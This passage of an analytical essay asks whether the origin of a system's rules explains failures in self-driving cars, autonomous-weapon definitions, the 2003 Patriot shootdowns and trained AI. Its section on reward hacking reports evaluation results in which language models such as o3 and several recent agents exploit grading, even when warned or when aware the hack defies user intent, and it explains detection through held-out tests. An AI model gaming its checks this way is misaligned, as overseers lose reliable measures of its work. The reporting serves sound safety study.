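The NTSB still found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes its finding from the interior video that "she was glancing away from the road for an extended period". An attentive person would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid her or at least slow down. The one-second delay was itself a rule about human position, since it left part of the emergency response to the operator on the assumption that she was ready.

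The investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare events begin to miss them within about half an hour. A supervisor in a car is also tempted to look away, because usually nothing happens when she does, and this makes the next glance at a phone seem safer.

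NHTSA's dealings with Tesla reflect the same concern. In an investigation now closed, the agency examined whether Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler assistance system, undermined the driver's supervision, and it counted 14 deaths in the incidents it considered. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla why a 2024 update removed the chime from the warning that FSD's vision was impaired and changed the warning from red to yellow. The letter also lists public statements that could mislead drivers about how much attention FSD needs. When someone asked whether he could text while using one version of FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

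The human's position is a better guide to all these problems than the source of the system's rules. From it, we can correctly predict that a supervisor with little to do will supervise badly, whether programmers or a training process produced the rules. It also points to useful remedies, such as cameras that check where the driver is looking.

### Tesla replaces its code with a network

Until late 2023, FSD used trained networks mainly to recognise its surroundings, while programmers' code made many of the decisions about what to do next. With version 12, which spread to customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code with a single network trained on millions of video clips. The change applied at first only to city streets. The company, the brand and many of the cars stayed the same, and drivers still had to supervise at Level 2. Researchers call this a natural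 experiment because the change varied one factor and left several others in place, although nobody made it for research.

A recall from before the change shows one kind of fault in written driving rules. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because FSD could roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign, although American traffic law requires a full stop whatever the conditions. Engineers had deliberately programmed the car to go through at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

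The people who wrote the rules had foreseen the situation in detail and chosen an illegal response, which is not quite the failure that the hypothesis expects of written rules. But the matching check still works, because anyone who knew the law and read the conditions would have spotted the problem before any car went on the road.

NHTSA opened its investigation of newer traffic violations on 7 October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million cars and starts from 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common reports were of cars running red lights or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. Some of the cars had stopped completely at the red light before driving on. Nobody appears to have designed this behavior, and the agency did not start with a list of conditions under which it would happen.

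Comparing these two cases may exaggerate the importance of the change of architecture, since one fault was deliberate and the other apparently was not. A fairer comparison starts in February 2023, a year before version 12 spread, when Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD could, among other faults, drive straight on from a turn-only lane. NHTSA's 2025 investigation includes eleven reports of cars that did this or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Customers may therefore have met much the same misbehaviour before and after Tesla replaced the code, and knowing the rule origin would not have helped anyone predict which traffic law the car would break.

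The investigation also covers both the older "Beta" versions and the newer "Supervised" ones, so some incidents may not involve the trained network. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked which software version each car was running, and the answers could separate the two. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but it obtained several extensions. Electrek (2026) reported that crash data, including video, were due by 9 March. The last known extension, granted in March, gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its own tests and software changes. Those two answers will cover only FSD (Supervised), the name Tesla adopted after version 12 arrived, so they may reveal little about the written code. The investigation still appears to be a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, with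 no published finding of a defect and no recall.

### Finding a fault, fixing it and proving the fix

Reading the rule was enough to diagnose the rolling stops, but to explain the red-light violations, investigators have to reconstruct what happened in each car. NHTSA asked for a timeline of every crash, beginning 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what the system perceived, whether that was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. A car that mistakes a red light for green needs a different repair from one that detects the red light but doesn't stop. If a system runs in separate written steps, an engineer can often find the faulty one by checking the result of each. A single network may have no such steps to check, although its developers can still train it to report what it detects.

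Finding and analysing relevant incidents is slow. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records Tesla's explanation that a keyword search had left 8,313 records for people to read, at about 300 a day. Tesla expected to analyse ten relevant incidents a week, so 80 incidents would take eight weeks. Most of the sorting would be necessary with any kind of software, because customers describe what their car did without knowing which component caused it. Rule origin matters more afterwards, when somebody has to explain the incidents.

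Public crash records often omit information an outsider would need for that explanation. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man in another car. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matches the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. Tesla had redacted parts of the report, and Lambert identifies the system only as "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot". A reader can work out the automation level from this, but not whether written or learned rules controlled the car.

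Written rules and trained networks are also repaired differently. Tesla ended the rolling stops with an update that switched the feature off. To fix a trained network, developers usually have to add examples or change the objective and then retrain it, which can break behaviour that worked before. Engineers call this a regression, and NHTSA asks Tesla in its July 2026 letter to explain how it defines and measures regressions. Developers can also restrict the network with a written rule, which is easier to check but can fail in situations they did not foresee.

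Several incidents in the red-light investigation happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. The agency did not explain how. If Tesla corrected a map, other junctions with the same error would need their own corrections. If it retrained the network on more junctions like Joppa's, the improvement might carry over elsewhere, but someone would have to test whether it did.

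NHTSA's other large FSD investigation concerns poor visibility, and in it the agency has begun to ask questions that suit learned rules but would have been pointless for the rolling-stop feature. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency is studying nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla had updated the software that detects impaired vision, and its own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The agency moved the case to its second stage in March 2026. In a July letter, it asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training and test data, how many hazards the detector missed, how many false alarms it raised, and where Tesla set the threshold for a warning. It also requested ten random training examples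 for each condition that should trigger the detector.

Proving a repair means something different for each kind of rule. Once Tesla had switched off the rolling-stop feature, engineers could confirm that the software no longer allowed it, although a car could still run a stop sign that it failed to see. A learned rule offers no single line to check, so developers have to count failures in tests. If n independent trials produce no failures at all, the true failure rate p is, with 95% confidence, below about

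p < 3 / n

Showing that a car runs fewer than one red light in 100,000 would take about 300,000 red lights without a violation. Tesla reports more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical event. By the same calculation, the rate of such events could still be as high as one in 77,000 tests. That estimate assumes that the tests were independent and resembled the roads where customers drive, but repeated runs through the same roundabout are not fully independent and are weak evidence about a junction in Maryland.

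Regulators can also close a case without this kind of proof. Electrek describes NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a car without anyone in the driver's seat. Tesla sent out six updates, the last of which added detections from a separate neural network. NHTSA then closed the case because incidents were few and minor, but said that closing it was not a finding that a defect "does not exist".

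### Why crash rates cannot settle the matter

It would be simpler to compare crashes per mile before and after version 12. But with a supervised system, the crash rate depends on the person as well as the software:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to correct

Suppose the old software made one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and drivers failed to correct one in 1,000 of them. That gives one crash per million miles. Now suppose the new software makes a tenth as many errors, but drivers have relaxed and miss one in 100. The crash rate is still one per million miles, even though the software is ten times better and the supervision is ten times worse. These numbers are invented, but they show how a steady crash rate can hide large changes in both the software and the supervision. Growing dependence on the software can also go unnoticed when the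 crash rate is falling.

Tesla's published figures measure this combination. Tesla reports that cars using FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features on. It attributes the difference to the software and to driver monitoring, driver education and warnings. It cautions that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which can influence when drivers switch FSD on. Tesla describes the figures as associations, not causal estimates.

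Comparing versions has further problems. Around the time of version 12, Tesla offered American owners a free month of FSD, which brought in drivers new to the system, and later in 2024 it relied more on the cabin camera to check drivers' attention. Newer cars had different cameras and computers. The network also learned from far more data over time, so a later improvement might come from the extra data rather than the switch to learned rules. The crash counts may also be incomplete. In the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

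A better test would run the last version with written control code and the first fully trained version in the same cars, on the same routes and with the same professional drivers, who would record every intervention. Tesla may have results like these from its own development. Outside researchers would also need to see what each version did wrong, because the hypothesis is about the kind of failure, which the number of interventions cannot show.

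### A recall with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates taxis at Level 4, so no driver is there to correct a mistake. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that bus cameras had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses while children were getting on or off. At least five happened after Waymo had told the district about a software update meant to fix the problem. In December the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles to formally register its repair, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

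Unlike Tesla's cars, Waymo's have no human supervisor to blame or warn, so responsibility fell on Waymo from the start and the remedy had to be in the software. But proving that the repair worked was as difficult as it is for Tesla's network. Waymo issued a fix that it believed worked, and an outside party with its own cameras later found more violations. Waymo's software combines learned and written parts, and the company has not disclosed which let the cars pass the buses. The case therefore shows that a higher level of automation does not make a repair easier to verify, but it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the origin of the rules.

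Tesla may eventually provide the missing comparison, in which the source of the rules stays roughly the same while the human position changes. Its Robotaxi service now uses an unsupervised version of FSD. If the taxis made the same errors as the supervised cars, those errors would come from the software, and any difference in how often they led to a crash would give some idea of how much supervision helps prevent crashes. There is little evidence so far. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition, opened in October, alleging that these taxis drive too fast near schools. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency counted four incidents, none of them a crash.

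## Autonomous weapons: definitions by human intervention and by capacity to learn

Governments that want to regulate autonomous weapons disagree about whether the definition should depend on where a weapon's decision rules come from. Most define an autonomous weapon as one that chooses and attacks a target without human intervention. China, Britain and France have each used stricter tests, such as whether the weapon learns during use, understands a commander's intent or changes its own operating rules. The choice matters because a treaty restricts only the weapons that fit its definition.

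### Choosing a target and attacking it

American policy on these weapons is set out in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks. If an operator selects the target and the weapon only tracks it, times the shot or homes in, the system is semi-autonomous. Some autonomous weapons are also operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. All of these categories are defined by the human's role. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version replaced "human operator" with "operator", but the change makes little difference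 because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted a report by consensus in early September 2026, according to its chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the characterisation that the experts agreed on, which covers systems that can find, choose and attack a target with no intervention from their operator, "in a way that results in loss of life".

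An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did not include loss of life in the characterisation and stated that a weapon used only to damage objects could still meet it. Lundgren and Wood doubt that the added words exclude much, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

Neither the American nor the UN definition depends on how the weapon recognises a target. The 2025 draft specified that a system still counts if a human operator set the parameters of the target. Many old weapons whose rules were written entirely by people therefore fit, including missiles that home in on radars, missile-defence guns and, on Lundgren and Wood's reading of such definitions, landmines. A pressure mine explodes if the weight on it exceeds a threshold, which is about the simplest written rule possible and can be carried out by a spring. The American directive does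 not apply to mines, but only because a separate list excludes them, along with unguided munitions and cyber capabilities.

### Stricter definitions

In a position paper for the UN experts in April 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. Such a weapon carries enough payload to kill, and it works without human intervention or control throughout the task. Nobody can stop it once it has started, and it kills regardless of conditions or targets. The last characteristic is "evolution": the weapon learns by interacting with its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

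If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, states would give up very little by accepting a ban. Few commanders want a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks indiscriminately, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A weapon that learned in the field but had a working off switch would fall outside the definition.

Britain's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It described an automated system, by contrast, as one that follows a predefined set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. Under the doctrine, an autonomous aircraft's overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be.

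This contrast between predefined rules and understanding comes close to a classification by rule origin, but the test is hard to apply. A drone that takes its orders through a language model can restate a commander's intent fluently, yet people could still disagree about whether it understands that intent. Lundgren and Wood point out that the definition was also politically useful, because it let Britain declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A 2022 doctrine replaced the definition with a softer version.

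France has long treated these weapons as a future technology. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the UN talks, recorded in 2017 that France and Italy wanted the category to cover only future technology, while Egypt thought it could include existing systems. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one programmed to be able to change its own operating rules, particularly for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. Under this definition, the weapon also computes its decisions without military command assessing the situation. The committee opposed such weapons but accepted partially autonomous ones under conditions. Of the three stricter definitions, the French one is the closest to self-generated rules, and its reference to a set framework makes it partly a test of revision authority.

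The table below applies each definition to three weapons that can all kill people. It assumes that China meant all five characteristics to be necessary.

| Weapon | US directive | UN experts, 2026 | China, 2018 | Britain, 2017 | French committee, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile interceptor with written rules, in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drone that picks targets with a frozen network | Yes | Yes | No | Only if it understands intent | No |
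| Drone that revises its targeting rules in flight | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody can stop it and it attacks indiscriminately | Only if it understands intent | Yes, if it goes beyond the set framework and no commander assesses the situation |

The Chinese and French definitions treat the interceptor and the frozen drone alike, although people wrote the interceptor's rules and training produced the drone's. They distinguish systems only by whether their rules change during use, which leaves out a familiar danger of learned rules. Wheeler retells a story, possibly a legend, about a network that developers trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. Most of the enemy tanks in the training pictures stood under cloudy skies, so the network learned to recognise clouds. A drone that fired based on that network's output would not be an autonomous weapon by either definition.

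### Learning as part of the definition

Lundgren and Wood call definitions of the American kind the "standard" view and stricter ones the "demanding" view, and criticise both. They find the standard view too broad for most purposes because, taken literally, it could include combat dogs, or a chatbot that picks out foreign social-media users and posts propaganda to them. It also depends on what a system can currently do, so a broken autonomous weapon would not count as one until somebody repaired it. They therefore limit the definition to "machine-based" weapons and add the words "if properly functioning". People can then add terms for a particular purpose, for example to specify which functions are autonomous, whether the targets are people or objects, and whether the system learns.

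Their main objection to the demanding view is that it prejudges the debate. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and it forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit. To comply, a state has to test the weapon. But a weapon that learns in the field and alters its own program could hardly pass, because the rules the testers examined might not be the ones it follows when it fires. If learning in use is part of what "autonomous weapon" means, all autonomous weapons are unlawful by definition, and nobody needs to examine the case for or against any particular one.

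This argument seems right about a definition that requires learning, as China's does. It is less convincing against Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition, which Lundgren and Wood chose as their main example. Under that definition, an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and "may also" have some ability to change its own transition rules.

Changing an internal state and changing a transition rule are very different abilities. A missile-defence radar changes its internal state whenever a sweep updates the estimated position of an aircraft, but the formula for the update stays the same. Changing a transition rule would mean replacing that formula. Of the two abilities, Taddeo and Blanchard's definition requires only the first, which ordinary missile-defence software already has. Lundgren and Wood conclude that any weapon with the abilities in the definition would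 be illegal to deploy. This overstates what the definition requires, although they add that Taddeo and Blanchard's later criticisms of such weapons do assume learning in use.

The claim about testing also has limits. Suppose a weapon may adjust one threshold among ten settings. Testers can try all ten before anyone deploys it, and whatever it learns, it can only arrive at a rule that they have seen. With ten thresholds of ten settings each, there are

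10¹⁰ = 10,000,000,000

possible rules, and testing one per second would take about 317 years. A network that can adjust millions of weights has far more. Learning within narrow limits might therefore pass a legal review, while open-ended learning could not, unless testers had some way to check many rules at once. Lundgren and Wood allow for some doubt here, since they write that learning weapons "almost certainly" cannot undergo the necessary tests.

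However widely the argument applies, it is a good reason to record where a weapon's decision rules come from when deciding how to oversee it. If learning in use makes earlier tests unreliable, an official who knows that a weapon learns can tell that passing a test before deployment is not enough and that somebody must control later changes. Lundgren and Wood accept a version of this, and would mention learning in narrower definitions to pick out weapons that are probably illegal and "worth pre-emptively banning".

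Making rule origin a condition for counting as an autonomous weapon does harm, because weapons with written or frozen rules would fall outside the regulations, although they can also kill the wrong people. Rule origin can instead help determine which checks a weapon needs once a broader definition has brought it under the regulations, much as a patient's age helps a doctor decide which screening to offer without determining who counts as a patient.

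This support comes from reasoning rather than a record of accidents. The reasoning concerns whether test results stay valid after the rules change, a problem that regulators of medical software also face. It does not establish that weapons that learn in use cause more harm than other weapons, or a different kind of harm.

### When an approved weapon changes

The American directive already works partly in this way. Its requirements for testing and approval vary with whether the software has changed, although its definition does not depend on where a weapon's decision rules come from. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. A later version needs a new review at both stages if its algorithms, targets or operating environments differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. After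 the first round of operational testing, testers must examine any new or revised operating state. The Department of Defense also requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in an unintended way.

These rules do not distinguish changes that engineers make from changes that a weapon makes itself. A strict reading would require review of both. But the two approvals come before development and before fielding, so a drone that revises its targeting rule during a mission does so after both. The directive also requires the armed services to monitor changes in system design that call for more testing. Monitoring might reveal the drone's new rule once it returned, but by then the drone could already have used that rule to attack.

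The UN experts' 2025 draft addressed this case more directly, calling on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This restricts revision authority, whatever the weapon's level of autonomy. However, "significantly" is open to interpretation, and the restriction does not cover changes outside the mission parameters. A weapon could keep its orders to attack tanks in one valley for two hours while changing what it classifies as a tank. A separate provision called for legal review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets, but, like the American directive, the draft did not explain how anyone could review a change during a mission.

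The 2025 draft did not require weapons to be predictable, a requirement that would have helped with learned rules. Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. By July 2026, the draft required all three, as well as explainability. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the draft and regarded these requirements as part of what makes the ban on indiscriminate weapons work in practice.

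Some governments objected that the words had no agreed meaning in the law of war. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September session, shows that the chair tried to keep them by explaining what each would require of these weapons. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the adopted report contains none of the four terms. Human Rights Watch does not mention the machine-learning measure among the deletions.

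The chair's summary retains a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. If governments read this strictly, it could still exclude a weapon whose rules change unpredictably. The report also requires human judgement and control, but governments will interpret that differently too. Türkiye is on record in a United Nations transcript as saying that it does not take this to mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

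### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies the objects its radar tracks by comparing features such as speed and flight path with criteria that people wrote. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned him of a hostile radar fired at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar, but nobody was hurt.

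Official inquiries found that the classification criteria had a gap and that the crews accepted the system's mistakes. An analyst who knew only where the system's decision rules came from would have expected the first problem and recommended reading the criteria before the war. Knowing only that the crews supervised a fast automatic system would have been enough to expect the second.

On 23 March a battery near the border between Iraq and Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on its way back to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's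 identification equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, and the board found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

The board traced the wrong label to the criteria, which had been written broadly enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter, to match the missiles Iraq was known to have. This is a typical failure of written rules. Before the war, a reviewer could have compared the criteria with the speeds and approach paths of allied aircraft and asked what would happen if an aircraft failed to identify itself.

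The criteria were only one reason the Tornado was shot down. The Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board also thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held their fire. More time or better information might therefore have saved the two men without any change to the rules.

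On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

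If Scharre's account is right, the two fatal incidents come close to a fair test, because the written rules were similar and the human roles differed. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, which is closer to approving than to supervising. In the second case, the machine would fire unless someone stopped it. Friendly airmen died in both cases because people relied on a wrong label from the software, but the human role did affect how that mistake led to a launch. Requiring the crew to wait would have helped in the first case, and a clearer display of the system's mode might have helped in the second.

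The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft had worked poorly and that air-defence units did not share a common picture of the sky. It also criticised the largely automatic operation, in which crews learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

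With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a good classification rule produces many false alarms. Suppose that the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would then raise about

41,000 / 10,000 ≈ 4

false alarms, against nine real ones. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would concern friendly aircraft, and a crew that trusted every warning would fire at all of them. The error rate here is invented, but the imbalance between missiles and aircraft was real, and it would have been easy to predict before the invasion.

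These failures also make the distinction between written and learned rules less clear. The Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, but the army used it when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. This is a form of distribution shift, which can affect written rules too, because people write them with certain conditions in mind. But a reviewer can still find the mismatch by reading a written rule.

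The Defense Science Board recommended giving the operators more involvement and control. Under the current directive, however, a Patriot battery defending a base could qualify for an exemption from the senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects, not people. Such weapons still need testing and a legal review. But the exemption relies on a human supervisor, the safeguard that failed in 2003, and it does not exclude weapons that learn in use. Excluding them would be a modest way to take account of where a weapon's decision rules come from without changing the definition.

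### What the 2026 review conference decided

When the experts finished their report, 76 states supported negotiations on a treaty. The parties to the convention met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Because they work by consensus, a single government can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the week. It began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both terms had been removed because Russia would not accept them.

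The parties agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether the result is binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

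None of the wording that Løvold quotes from the mandate or its earlier versions mentions learning, or anything else about how a weapon gets its rules. According to Løvold, the governments argued over the legal status of the instrument and hardly at all over which features of a weapon it should restrict. The expert group can still take up the 2025 measure against real-time machine learning, but any of the 128 parties could block it.

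## Training on a fixed objective: one origin, two kinds of failure

A learned rule scored well in training, but it can still go wrong in two ways. In specification gaming, the objective rewards behaviour that people did not want, and training finds that behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is right, but the rule scored well by relying on something that held only in training, so in new conditions the system competently pursues the wrong goal. The hypothesis about rule origin puts both failures in one class and recommends examining the objective and testing under new conditions. If each check catches only one of the failures, someone who knows only that a rule came from training cannot tell which check to choose.

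### The boat that never finished its race

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to higher reward. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the race well enough.

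OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the program instead found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track. The program scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, a payment for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best overall unless they are potential-based. In a potential-based scheme, designers choose a measure of progress Φ, such as distance along the course, and pay only for changes in it. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, a move from position s to position s′ earns

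Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

CoastRunners gave points for hitting targets, and the boat could hit three on every lap of the lagoon. A reward for progress along the course would have given nothing for a lap, because the boat ends where it started. A reviewer could have spotted the problem before any training by asking whether a boat could keep earning points without finishing. Someone who watched the boat for a minute would have noticed it too. Training on more race courses would not have helped much, because circling the lagoon would still have earned the most points on this one. OpenAI mostly suggested ways to get a better objective, such as imitating human players or asking people to rate the program's attempts.

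### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can grade, for example by running tests on the code a model writes. A model can get a high grade by solving the problem or by exploiting the grading. Researchers call the latter reward hacking, and it is the same kind of failure as the one in CoastRunners.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of software and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set, HCAST. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on the other set, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%, and o3 eventually hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function, but the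 RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

The CoastRunners program had no general knowledge of boat races, whereas o3 can describe what its users want. After o3 planned a hack on one task, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all 10 times. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference to how often o3 hacked. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts. An evaluator therefore cannot rule out reward hacking by checking that a model understands the task.

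Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested seven more recent agents on three data-modelling tasks, each with a shortcut that the agents were free to ignore. In one task, the agent has to predict a number y for each row of a table. Each row comes from some source e, such as a particular user or device, and

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

Here x is the row's 50 measurements, and β is the weights that a model can legitimately learn. The offset bₑ depends only on the source, so nobody can predict it from the measurements. But the same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can get an excellent public score by averaging each source's known values, although this lookup is useless on a hidden test with new sources.

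Two language model judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it often recorded no experiments. In the runs where it did, the rate was 46.8%. Adding a warning about reward hacking to the prompt lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%. With the warning, GPT-5.4 hacked much less often, but DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often.

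In runs that both judges classed as hacking, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method at least 88% of the time. This is evidence against the objection that an agent without a warning might take the lookup for a legitimate method. The hidden test was more useful than the warning. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the median error rose by about 1.0 between the public and hidden tests in hacked runs, and by about 0.01 in the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this does not independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show how an overseer can detect this kind of hacking by holding back some fresh data.

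Reward hacking also distorts the measurements people use to decide how much oversight a model needs. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that it also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

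These percentages do not form a trend, because each depends on how easily a model could reach the grading and on what the evaluators counted. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them for such reasons, but it does cite one comparison within a single model family. On a tool-use benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the grading in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a sibling tuned with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Both models have learned rules, so if this difference is typical, the kind of training greatly affects how often systems with learned rules exploit their grading.

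### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues set out to produce a failure under a correct objective. They used the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the researchers' goal. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin stood at the far right. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places that the character could reach.

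The program still avoided the enemies, jumped the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. During training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour one over the other.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and counted how often the program got the coin. It succeeded in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that only moves or jumps to the right succeeded in 55.50%. The small difference could reflect the trained program's skill at staying alive, so it probably got most of its coins by accident. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

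Langosco and colleagues also trained programs on levels where the coin was sometimes elsewhere. Placing it at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so more often reduced it further. The reward stayed the same throughout. A reviewer would have found nothing to correct in the CoinRun objective, but testing the program with the coin moved would have revealed the problem almost immediately.

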